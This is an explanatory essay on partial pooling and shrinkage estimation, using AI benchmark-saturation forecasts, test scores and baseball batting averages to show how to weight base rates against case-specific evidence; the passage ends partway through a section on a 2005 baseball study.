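# Partial pooling: combining case-specific forecasts about AI with historical base rates

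## Base rates, case-specific reasoning and the problem of weighing them

Partial pooling is a family of statistical methods for estimating something about one case by combining the evidence on that case with the record of similar ones. The methods calculate where the estimate falls between the value suggested by the case's own evidence and the group average. Statisticians use them in sport, education and medicine. Forecasters face the same problem in predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone or how likely it is to cause some harm. They have both the history of comparable events and the details of the present case, and most combine the two intuitively.

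One example of the difficulty is predicting how many months after a new benchmark's release the best score on it will exceed 90%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems.

The new benchmark will be RoboDojo, a recent set of robot manipulation tasks. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) measures the share of a benchmark's tasks on which the best robot-control program can expect to succeed at least half the time. We will call this share the score. The paper calls a benchmark saturated once its score reaches 90%, because so few tasks remain that could separate the best programs from one another. RoboDojo's score rose from 11% to 44% in the four months after its release.

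One forecaster looks at four earlier sets of robot tasks that were hard at their release. They saturated after 7, 16, 21 and at most 12 months, an average of at most 14. Another forecaster looks only at RoboDojo, whose score rose 33 points in four months, a little over eight a month. At that pace, the remaining 46 points would take another five and a half months, so the score would pass 90% about nine and a half months after release.

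Both estimates are reasonable but uncertain. The 14-month estimate rests on four cases, the longest of which is three times the shortest. The estimate of nine and a half months rests on a straight line through two points, which assumes that the last tasks are no harder than the first. Progress on other benchmarks has often slowed near the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the best scores over time on five well-known tests of language models. On two of them, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the best-fitting curve flattened out at 94% and 92%. If RoboDojo's curve bends in the same way, nine and a half months is too short. A sensible forecaster will want some mixture of the two estimates, but the result could be eleven months or thirteen, depending on how much weight each gets.

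### The two views

The 14-month figure is a base rate, which measures how often or how much something happened across a set of past cases, called the reference class. The nine-and-a-half-month figure is a case-specific forecast, an estimate that a person or model builds from the details of the case at hand.

Psychologists call these two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view, a distinction that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993, as Beck recounts in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* The inside view concentrates on the case, its plan and its obstacles, while the outside view concentrates on the statistics of a class of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo include extrapolating current trends in the inside view, so the line through RoboDojo's scores belongs there, even though it consists only of data.

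Not everyone now uses "outside view" to mean reasoning from a reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed things that people in AI forecasting circles called an outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys, corrections for suspected bias and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. He complained that the term gives these other habits the good reputation of reference classes without justification. One reader replied that the broad distinction had been useful for years and that misuse is a poor reason to drop a term. Narrower terms are safer here, because calculating a weight requires specifying exactly what is being weighted.

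The good reputation comes partly from experiments on what happens when people neglect base rates. In one that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973, participants read short personality sketches. Some heard that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, others that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants used these proportions correctly when asked about a person picked at random, but largely ignored them when asked about a particular sketch, judging by the description instead.

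### Start from the base rate, then adjust

The standard remedy is to look up the base rate first. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who ran large forecasting tournaments, found a group of unusually accurate participants and named them superforecasters. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) reproduces his example of how they would estimate the chance that a particular family, the Renzettis, owns a pet. A superforecaster starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and only then adjusts that figure up or down using details about the Renzettis.

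Working forecasters describe much the same routine. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview with two of RAND's best performers in a small tournament, Chris Adams says he forecast wildfires by building a July trend from past data, then raised it slightly because the official climate outlook was hotter and drier than usual. His colleague Joseph Matveyenko passes on a mentor's tip to use the base rate as the first forecast.

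Forecasters have little guidance on how far to adjust a base rate for case-specific evidence. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) advise striking the right balance between the inside and outside views. Their example is the economist Larry Summers, who was said to double any time estimate from an employee and then move to the next larger unit, so that one hour became two days. Summers's rule is a joke, but it does specify the size of the adjustment. An early reader of the commandments objected that most of them recommend a balance between two extremes without specifying where it is. Beck writes that there are "no hard and fast rules" and suggests asking whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically.

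That question is a good one, but Beck's own example shows that it settles little. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecaster of American inflation could have noted that inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the past 73 years, or in none of the past 30. Conditions had plainly changed, but Beck, an experienced forecaster, stayed too close to the base rate and missed the surge. The participants given the personality sketches made the opposite mistake and gave base rates too little weight, so advising all forecasters to rely more on base rates, or less, cannot be right.

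When news seems to justify a jump from 20% to 80%, Matveyenko might at first move a third of the way, to 40%. This guards against overreaction, but it is a rule for updating an earlier forecast, and a fixed third takes no account of whether the news is a solid new dataset or a rumour. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a corrective procedure in which the size of the adjustment depends on the quality of the evidence. Partial pooling does the same with a more elaborate method.

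The advice to start from the base rate also assumes that there is only one. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a text for a forecasting course, considers how likely Joe Biden was, as of November 2021, to be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run to completion, or 84%. Excluding presidents who left office before the point in the term that Biden had reached raises this to 92%. A life table for a man of 78 gives 85%. These three figures happen to be close.

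For benchmarks, the choice of reference class changes the average lifetime. Another set of robot tasks, the easier version of RoboTwin 2.0, was saturated on the day of its release. Counting its lifetime as zero lowers the average from 14 months to about 11, though a forecaster who knows that RoboDojo has already survived four months has good reason to leave it out. Widening the class to include tests of language models pushes the average up. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, the host says that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, says that GPQA lasted about two years and credits the many experts who wrote and cross-checked its questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives his explanation some wider support. It studied 60 language-model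 benchmarks and found that expert-curated ones were more resistant to saturation, while keeping the test questions private made little difference. However, the benchmarks differed in age, which makes the finding on curation harder to interpret.

Averaging only the lifetimes of benchmarks that models have already saturated underestimates how long benchmarks last, because it leaves out those still unsaturated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted 27 benchmarks on which at least one family of models had passed 80% and 25 on which none had. All but two of those 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. The average can also be too long, if newer benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI, and says that tests meant to be challenging for years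 now saturate in months.

So the forecaster has to choose a reference class before adjusting anything, and that choice draws on the judgement that the base rate was supposed to constrain. In the essay *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster worries that it may be "inside-views all the way down". A common answer, recommended in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, is to use several reference classes and weight each by how relevant it seems. This is better than relying on one class, but it adds more weights that the forecaster has to choose by intuition.

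### What is wrong with a hidden weight

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the RoboDojo score will pass 90% in 12 months, and it does so in nine. The forecaster may have used a poor reference class or a poor extrapolation, or may have weighted two good estimates badly. Nobody, including the forecaster, can tell which from the final number alone. If the forecaster had recorded the two estimates, 14 months and nine and a half months, and the even split between them, they could have learned something from the error. After thirty questions recorded this way, anyone could calculate which split would have produced the smallest errors. Nobody can do that when only the final forecasts are recorded, and even a good record on those forecasts does not show that the weighting was good.

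A forecaster who doesn't state how much weight each kind of evidence gets can also shift that weight towards the answer they already prefer. The same course text describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author had put Trump in a class of media-friendly candidates who could never be president, found that no such candidate had ever won, and then raised the estimate from 0% to 3% because Trump was polling strongly. The class was obviously chosen to produce a low number, and the increase to 3% is just as suspect, because the author gave no reason why strong polls should add three points rather than thirty.

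Two people can accept both figures, 14 months from the past and 9.5 months from the present trend, and still disagree because they weight them differently. One gives the past three times as much weight as the present trend and arrives at about 13 months. The other does the reverse and arrives at about 10.5. Reviewing the scores won't settle this, because they already agree about the scores.

Something similar may be happening in the argument over AI risk, where the gaps are far larger. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially moved the other. For a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11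 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The groups also gave similar probabilities for the arrival of very capable AI by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But they started from different comparisons. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to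 theoretical arguments with many steps. Differences in weighting may not explain the whole gap, since the groups also disagreed about matters of fact, such as how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. The forecasts came without separate weights, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to weighting.

The case for weighing base rates and case-specific reasoning by intuition depends on feedback. Tetlock and Gardner compare forecasting to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a physics textbook, and say that the skill comes from practice with clear feedback. This is plausible for questions that resolve within months, where a forecaster who has answered hundreds may have a well-trained sense of how far to adjust. A question about 2100 gives no feedback in time to be useful, and weights learned from elections and wildfires may not suit it. Kokotajlo, who admits to having mixed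 methods by intuitive weights himself, says that Tetlock never advised doing so and that it was not the lesson of the tournaments.

### Three ways to pool

Statisticians face the same choice whenever they estimate many similar things at once. Imagine a biologist who wants to know the average weight of the trout in each of twelve lakes. She nets several hundred fish in each of the first eleven, but the weather turns at the twelfth and she catches only two, both enormous. She plots the average weight of the fish she caught in each lake as a dot, and draws a horizontal line at the average for all the lakes. The twelfth dot is far above the line.

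She could leave every dot where it is, which is called no pooling. Each lake's estimate then uses only that lake's fish, so she would conclude from just two fish that the twelfth lake has giant trout. She could instead use complete pooling and move every dot onto the line. Every lake's estimate would then be the group average, and she would lose what she learned about each of the other lakes from several hundred fish.

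Partial pooling moves each dot part of the way towards the line. The dots based on hundreds of fish hardly move, but the twelfth moves a long way because two fish are weak evidence. How far it moves also depends on how much the other lakes vary. If their dots are close to the line, lakes in these mountains differ little, so the two big fish were probably luck and the twelfth dot should drop almost all the way. If the other dots are widely scattered, a lake of large trout is not unusual, and the twelfth dot should stay higher. The biologist can use the catches to calculate how far to move each dot, rather than judge it by feel.

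RoboDojo is like the twelfth lake. No pooling gives an estimate of nine and a half months, and complete pooling gives 14 months. Partial pooling gives a figure in between, which depends on how much benchmark lifetimes really differ and how far an extrapolation from four months of scores tends to miss. Someone could collect data on both for robot benchmarks. For an existential catastrophe, there is no set of comparable past cases, or at least none that both camps in the 2023 study would accept. Whether a calculated weight can replace the intuitive one therefore depends on the forecast, particularly on how many past cases there are and whether they belong in the same group.

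## How partial pooling calculates the weight

Partial pooling sets the weight by comparing the between-case spread with the error of the case-specific evidence. The spread, written τ (tau), is the standard deviation of the true values across the group. The error, written σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the gap between the case-specific estimate and the true value.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with invented numbers than with RoboDojo's. Suppose benchmarks of a certain kind take an average of 24 months to saturate (the group mean, μ or mu), with a standard deviation of 10 months (τ). A forecaster who has studied a new benchmark of this kind predicts that it will take 12 months. This forecaster's earlier predictions were too high about as often as too low, and their errors had a standard deviation of 8 months (σ).

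### The normal model

The standard model for this situation is hierarchical, meaning that each case has its own true value, drawn from a shared distribution. On the first level, the benchmarks' true lifetimes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. On the second, each forecast equals the true lifetime plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The example treats μ and τ as known, though in practice someone has to estimate them from past cases.

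The pooled estimate is a weighted average. If w is the weight on the case, it equals w times the forecast plus (1 − w) times the group mean. It can go wrong in two ways. It takes on a share w of the forecaster's error, and it misses a share (1 − w) of whatever makes this benchmark unlike the average one. If the forecaster's errors have nothing to do with how unusual the benchmark is, the expected squared error is the sum of two terms:

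w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ²

Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where wσ² = (1 − w)τ², and solving for w gives:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Win Vector's *Partial Pooling*, a programming tutorial, derives the weight this way. The derivation does not require the bell curves, which are needed only to describe the remaining uncertainty.

In the example, the weight on the forecast is 100 / (100 + 64), or 0.61. The pooled estimate is 0.61 × 12 + 0.39 × 24, or about 16.7 months. Changing τ or σ moves it a long way, even though the forecast stays at 12 months and the group mean at 24:

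| Between-case spread (τ), months | Error of the forecast (σ), months | Weight on the forecast | Pooled estimate, months | Remaining standard deviation, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.28 | 20.6 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.12 | 22.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 8 | 0.93 | 12.8 | 7.7 |

As τ approaches zero, so does the weight on the forecast. If every benchmark of this kind lasts almost exactly 24 months, a forecast of 12 months is almost certainly wrong, and complete pooling is correct. As σ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1, which means no pooling, because a forecaster who is never wrong doesn't need a base rate. Gelman and Hill, in *Multilevel linear models*, point out that choosing either extreme fixes τ at an arbitrary value. When τ can be estimated from the data, they see no reason to do this except convenience.

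The formula also helps with the two people who weighted RoboDojo's past and present three to one in opposite directions. The weight on the present trend divided by the weight on the past equals τ² / σ². Giving the present trend three times the weight therefore implies that the spread of benchmark lifetimes is about 1.7 times the typical extrapolation error, while giving the past three times the weight implies that the error is about 1.7 times the spread. The two people may not have had these claims in mind, but they can now look for records that would test them.

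Small mistakes in the weight do little harm. In the example, the best weight gives a typical error of 6.2 months, and an even split gives 6.4. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.8 keeps the typical error below 7 months, compared with 8 for the forecast alone and 10 for the base rate alone. A forecaster who blends the two by feel could easily land in that range. Blending by feel is riskier when τ and σ differ greatly. With τ at 3 months and σ at 8, an even split gives a typical error of 4.3 months, which is worse than ignoring the forecast.

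Win Vector tested the method on simulated data, with ten locations and three noisy measurements at each. Over 1,000 runs, pooling reduced the average squared error for one location from 31.7 to 15.0. The simulation favoured pooling because its author deliberately made the locations similar. However, pooling achieved this reduction even though the program put too much weight on each location's own average, roughly half when the true values justified only about a fifth. The program treated all the scatter among the ten measured averages as real differences between locations, although most of it was noise.

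### How uncertain the answer is

A Bayesian calculation gives the same weight. It starts with a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown before seeing the evidence, and updates it with the evidence to get a posterior, the distribution afterwards. Here the prior is the bell curve of benchmark lifetimes and the evidence is the forecast.

The algebra is simplest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. As the tutorial site fiveMinuteStats works out, the posterior is another bell curve, and its precision is the sum of the other two. The group contributes 1/100 and the forecast 1/64. The forecast's share of the total is 0.61, the same weight as before. Turning the total back into a standard deviation gives:

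posterior standard deviation = √(τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²))

In the example, the pooled estimate has a standard deviation of about 6.2 months, compared with 10 for the group and 8 for the forecaster. This is a modest improvement on the forecaster, and the 95% range still runs from about 4 to 29 months.

The pooled standard deviation of 6.2 months depends on τ and σ but not on the forecast itself, which is a weakness of the model. If the forecaster had said 84 months, the pooled estimate would be about 61 months, again with a standard deviation of 6.2, even though 61 months is far from both the group's record and the forecast. A sensible person would suspect that this benchmark does not belong with the others, or that the forecast contains a mistake. A model built from two bell curves allows for neither possibility, so it still takes a weighted average, with no increase in uncertainty.

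The weighted average also underestimates how unusual the unusual cases are. Benchmarks that the forecaster expects to last 12 months last 16.7 months on average, so 16.7 is the right prediction for them. But for benchmarks that actually last 12 months, the forecasts average 12, and pooling raises that average to 16.7, which is nearly five months too long. This bias is acceptable because, before the outcome, nobody can tell a short-lived benchmark from an ordinary one with a mistaken forecast.

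### Counting the group as extra observations

The case-specific evidence is often an average of several measurements. If one measurement has an error of σ, the average of n independent ones has a squared error of σ²/n, and the weight on the case becomes n / (n + σ²/τ²). The group average then gets as much weight as σ²/τ² additional measurements would.

Gelman and Hill work this out for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. They took logarithms of 919 measurements from 85 counties in Minnesota, partly because radon levels are always positive. (Logarithms would also suit benchmark lifetimes, since a bell curve in months allows some probability of a negative lifetime.) After they adjusted for the floor on which each measurement was taken, the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale was 0.76 among houses within a county and 0.33 among county averages. The ratio of the squares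 is a little over five, so the statewide pattern carries as much weight as about five measurements from a county. Lac Qui Parle, the county with the highest average, had only two measurements, so its own data get a little over a quarter of the weight, much like the trout lake where the biologist caught two fish.

Proportions work in a similar way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI companies miss 20% of the release dates they announce, and that this average gets as much weight as 10 observed cases. One company has missed three of its last five dates, or 60%. Partial pooling adds 2 imaginary misses in 10 announcements to the 3 real misses in 5, which gives an estimate for this company of 5 in 15, or 33%.

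The model behind this is the beta-binomial. Its prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After s successes and f failures, the posterior mean is:

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

In the example, a is 2, b is 8, and a "success" is a missed date. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, calls a + b the prior's effective sample size and shows that the result is again a weighted average, with sample sizes in place of precisions. The company's own record of five dates therefore gets 5/15 of the weight. For a company that had met all five dates, the estimated chance of a miss would be 2/15, or 13%, rather than the 0% in its own record.

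The 10 depends on how much companies differ, not on how many past cases are in the group. A forecaster with thousands of announcements on file might still be right to count the average as worth only 10 cases, because more data make the estimates of the mean and the spread more reliable but don't make the companies more alike. For a beta distribution with a mean of 20%, being worth 10 cases means that the companies' true rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If that standard deviation were only 4 points, the average would be worth about 100 cases, and the company with three misses in five would get 22%.

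### Kelley's formula for test scores

Educational testers were making this calculation long before computers made hierarchical models practical. Truman Kelley, an American psychologist and statistician, gave them a formula in the 1920s for estimating a student's true score, meaning the average the student would get over a very large number of equivalent tests:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

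If the group mean is 70, the reliability is 0.8 and a student scores 90, the estimated true score is 86.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between students. True scores have variance τ² and measurement errors have variance σ², so reliability is τ² / (τ² + σ²), the same as the weight in the normal model. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, assumes that true scores and errors are normally distributed and derives Kelley's formula as the posterior mean. The posterior standard deviation is what testers call the standard error of estimation.

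Reliability is also the squared correlation between observed and true scores, which *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the testing profession, calls its canonical definition. Testers can't observe true scores, so they can't calculate this correlation directly. But if the same students take two equivalent versions of a test, the unsquared correlation between their two sets of scores equals the reliability. Testers can therefore calculate the weight without knowing any student's true score. Forecasters have to wait for outcomes, but they can then compare each forecast with what happened.

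One critic within testing, Brennan (2012), objects in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that the formula's estimates are biased, just as pooled estimates are biased for the benchmarks that really last 12 months. A student could fairly complain about earning a 90 but receiving an 86 because of how classmates performed. Forecasting benchmarks doesn't raise this fairness concern, so a forecaster who wants the smallest error over many questions should accept the bias.

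Brennan's other, stronger objection is that every student belongs to many groups, such as a school, a sex and an age band, and each group has its own mean. In theory, a student has as many estimated true scores as groups. This is the reference class problem again, and the choice of group affects the weight as well as the mean. Lewis warns that reliability in one population cannot be carried over to another. If the forecaster who misses by 8 months moves to a narrower class of benchmarks, with a spread of 4 months instead of 10, the right weight on the forecast falls from 0.61 to 0.20, even though the forecaster is just as accurate as before.

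### Kahneman and Tversky's five steps

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) proposes a procedure for experts whose forecasts have no statistical model behind them. An analyst takes the expert through the procedure, which the paper illustrates with a forecast of a forthcoming book's sales.

The expert first chooses a reference class, such as books on the same topic. The expert then finds the average sales in that class, here 4,000 copies, and how widely sales vary. Third, the expert makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the book, here 12,000 copies.

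The fourth step is to rate how predictable such outcomes are, from 0 to 1. The ideal measure is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If no record exists, the analyst can ask how often the expert would pick the better seller from two manuscripts. An answer of 80% becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, because guessing would be right half the time and should score zero.

In the last step, the analyst multiplies the difference between the intuitive estimate and the class average by this number, then adds the result to the average. The expert's estimate was 8,000 copies above the average of 4,000, and 0.6 × 8,000 is 4,800, so the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies.

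The conversion from 80% to 0.6 is the roughest part, and Kahneman and Tversky called it a crude approximation. If predictions and sales jointly follow bell curves, an expert who orders 80% of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.81, and the corrected estimate rises to about 10,500. They also acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Its mathematical basis is sound, but this doesn't guarantee that experts can judge how accurately they predict. Kahneman and Tversky warned that hindsight makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were, and that people tend to remember the times a strong first impression proved right.

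The corrected forecasts will hardly ever identify a best-seller, and an expert might complain about this. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional.

They also give a rule for finding the width of the range around the estimate, which is to multiply the width of the range for the whole class by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, the range for one book is still 92% as wide as the range for all books, which many of their students found hard to believe. The rule is equivalent to the formula for the posterior standard deviation. In the benchmark example, r² is 0.61, so the posterior standard deviation is 10 × √(1 − 0.61), or 6.2 months.

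### Why one method squares the correlation

Kelley multiplies the distance from the average by a squared correlation, while Kahneman and Tversky multiply it by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, Kelley's method would keep 36% of the distance and Kahneman and Tversky's would keep 60%. Both methods can be right because they start from different numbers.

A raw test score is the true score plus an error, so raw scores are more spread out than true scores. In the benchmark example, the lifetimes have a standard deviation of 10 months, but forecasts that equal the lifetime plus an error have a standard deviation of √(100 + 64), or about 12.8 months. Kelley's multiplier has to remove this extra spread as well as allow for the uncertainty.

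Intuitive estimates usually vary no more than the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people predict by matching. For example, an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of others predicts sales in the top 5%. Because the editor predicts the sales figure at the same rank as the impression, the predictions vary exactly as much as real sales do. They therefore need no rescaling, only an adjustment for uncertainty.

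Both methods give an estimate of 16.7 months for the same benchmark. The correlation between forecasts and lifetimes is 10 / 12.8, or 0.78, and its square is 0.61. Kelley's method starts from the raw forecast of 12 months, which is 12 below the mean of 24, and multiplies that difference by 0.61 to get 7.3. The other method starts from the lifetime that a person who predicts by matching would choose. The forecast is 0.94 standard deviations below the mean on the scale of forecasts, and the matching point on the scale of outcomes is 14.6 months, or 9.4 below the mean. Multiplying 9.4 by 0.78 also gives 7.3.

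Using the wrong multiplier skews the estimate somewhat. Applying the squared correlation to the matched estimate gives 18.3 months, which is too close to the base rate, and applying the plain correlation to the raw forecast gives 14.6 months, which is too far from it. To check whether an expert was matching, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking what share of manuscripts would have impressed the expert more and what share of books sell more copies than the expert predicted. If the two shares are about equal, the expert was matching and the plain correlation applies.

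Some forecasters will have already moved their estimate towards the base rate by starting from it, as Tetlock advises. Shrinking that estimate again would count the base rate twice. A record of past forecasts and outcomes gives the right multiplier whether or not the forecaster has already shrunk the estimate. The multiplier is always the correlation between forecasts and outcomes times the standard deviation of the outcomes, divided by the standard deviation of the forecasts. It equals 1 for a forecaster who has already shrunk by the right amount.

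## Estimating the weight from past cases: Stein's result and baseball

The benchmark example took the group mean μ and the between-case spread τ as known. A forecaster usually has only a noisy estimate for each case and must infer μ and τ from those estimates. Statisticians use the term empirical Bayes for estimating the shared distribution from the data and then treating it as known.

The best-known argument for doing this began with a theorem by the American statistician Charles Stein, and it does not assume a shared distribution. Stein thanked two colleagues for overcoming his conviction that the theorem must be false.

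### Stein's result

Suppose someone measures several quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have the same known standard deviation, σ. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, judged estimates by their expected total squared error across all the quantities. Some methods have a smaller expected total than the obvious estimates whatever the true values are, but only when there are three or more quantities. With one or two, any method that does better for some true values does worse for others.

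Stein's paper proved that better methods exist, and in 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. The user picks a target value for each quantity before seeing the data. If there are k quantities, and S is the sum of the squared distances between measurements and targets, then:

estimate = target + (1 − (k − 2)σ²/S) × (measurement − target)

If every target is exactly right, the expected total squared error is 2σ², compared with kσ² for the raw measurements. The total rises towards kσ² as the true values move away from the targets but never reaches it, so bad targets make the gain small without causing an expected loss. Morris and Lysy (2012) point out in their review of the theory, *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, that the targets can be any fixed values.

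Forecasters rarely have good targets ready in advance. A later version, suggested by Dennis Lindley, uses the average of the measurements as the target for all of them:

estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)σ²/S) × (measurement − average)

S is now the sum of squared distances from that average. The 2 becomes a 3 because the target is also estimated from the data, and the guarantee now holds only for four or more quantities. The expression in the first pair of brackets is w, the weight on the case. If w is negative, the user sets it to zero, which is complete pooling.

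### Why pooling lowers the total error

Errors tend to spread measurements out. An error can move a single measurement towards the target or away from it, but on average the measurement's squared distance from the target is the true value's squared distance plus σ². A set of raw measurements is therefore usually farther from any target than the true values are, even if the target is badly chosen.

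Suppose there are 100 quantities with σ equal to 1, and the squared distances from the targets add up to 150. Errors account for about 100 of this, which leaves about 50 for the real distances. Multiplying every distance by a number c gives a total squared error of about 100c² + 50(1 − c)², the same trade-off as for a single benchmark. The total is smallest when c is 50/150, or one third, which reduces it from 100 to about 33. Stein gave an informal argument of this kind before the proof.

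This subtraction doesn't work with one measurement. If the measurement is 3 units from the target, the true distance might be 2 with an error of 1 outwards, or 4 with an error of 1 inwards. The errors' total contribution becomes more predictable as the number of measurements, k, grows. With only a few, it is less predictable, and the formula shrinks the measurements less than the rough argument would, using k − 2 instead of k. When k is 2, the formula doesn't change the measurements.

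This argument doesn't require the quantities to be related. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss a statistician who estimates the abilities of 18 baseball players together with the share of cars in Chicago that are foreign. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, pooling with the players' averages of around 27% lowers the estimate. If the statistician had recorded the 60% that are domestic instead, pooling would have lowered that figure too. The two estimates can't both be right, because they add up to less than 100%. Pooling still reduces the expected total error whichever share the statistician records.

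The reduction is small, though, when the true values are far apart, because S is then large and the multiplier is close to 1. So although Stein's theorem applies to unrelated quantities, there is little practical reason to pool them.

### How the spread of the estimates reveals τ

When the cases come from a shared distribution, the variance of the raw estimates is on average τ² + σ², as with test scores. Subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ², and its square root is the estimate of τ. If the raw estimates vary no more than errors alone would cause, the estimate of τ is zero.

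The weight on the case, τ² / (τ² + σ²), equals 1 − σ² / (τ² + σ²). Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the 1961 formula by putting an estimate of 1 / (τ² + σ²) into the second expression. The usual estimate of the variance τ² + σ² is S/(k − 1), but because that estimate is noisy, its reciprocal, (k − 1)/S, is too large on average. Using (k − 3)/S instead removes this bias exactly.

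Estimating the weight reduces accuracy somewhat. With ten cases, fixed targets and τ equal to σ, the expected total error is 20% higher than if τ were known. The increase is larger with fewer cases, which is a serious problem for forecasts with only four or five precedents.

The method also needs a separate value for σ, because the spread of the raw estimates gives only the sum of the two variances. In baseball, σ can be calculated with the binomial formula, but for a forecaster's predictions it can only be estimated from a record of past errors.

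### Eighteen players in 1970

A baseball player's batting average is the share of his at-bats (official turns at bat) that end in a hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used 18 major league players' averages over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be hard for the method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

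The 18 early averages had a mean of .265 and ranged from .156 to .400. A player who gets a hit 26.5% of the time will, over 45 at-bats, have an average that varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.265 × 0.735 / 45), or .066. The observed averages had a standard deviation of .070, so chance alone could explain nearly all of their spread. S is 0.0824, and the weight on a player's own average is:

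w = 1 − 15 × 0.066² / 0.0824 ≈ 0.21

This corresponds to a τ of about .034. Frank Robinson, for example, had 17 hits in 45 at-bats, an average of .378. That is .112 above the mean, and 0.21 × .112 is .024, so the pooled prediction is .289. Robinson hit .298 over the rest of the season.

Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to a scale on which σ is 1 for every player, and got almost the same weight. On that scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the pooled ones. Pooling gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives the totals for the untransformed averages as 0.077 and 0.022, so pooling cut the typical error from about .065 to about .035.

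Before this test, the statistician John Tukey had said that such methods would not reduce error by more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris chose examples where they expected the method to work, but they wrote that they had not suppressed any negative results.

However, the baseball result gives little evidence about the value of calculating w. Ignoring the players' individual averages and predicting .265 for all 18 would have given a total squared error of about 0.024 on the untransformed scale, almost as low as the 0.022 from partial pooling. Most of the improvement came from giving little weight to averages based on only 45 at-bats. The calculation was still useful because it showed, from the early averages alone, that they deserved only a fifth of the weight.

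Estimating τ also makes the predictions less certain, especially for extreme cases, because an error in w matters more when a case is far from the group average. Efron's chapter adds a term for this, which makes the range about 1.6 times as wide for a player two standard errors above the average, as Clemente was. Such ranges can still be narrower than those from raw estimates. *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator* (Morris, 1977) reports an application in which they were 37% narrower and contained the true values more often than their stated confidence level required.

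In most data, some cases have better evidence than others. Efron and Morris's second example was the rate of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above its expected rate, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The next highest was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Pooling cut the first figure to 3.5% and the second to 19%, which reversed their order. Someone who ranks AI benchmarks or companies by raw averages risks putting those with the least data at the top.

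### A full season in 2005

Brown (2008), *In-season prediction of batting averages*, ran a larger and less tidy test. He used each batter's record from the first three months of the 2005 season to predict his average over the remaining three. He based the estimates on the 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in the first half and checked them on the 499 who also had at least 11 in the second.

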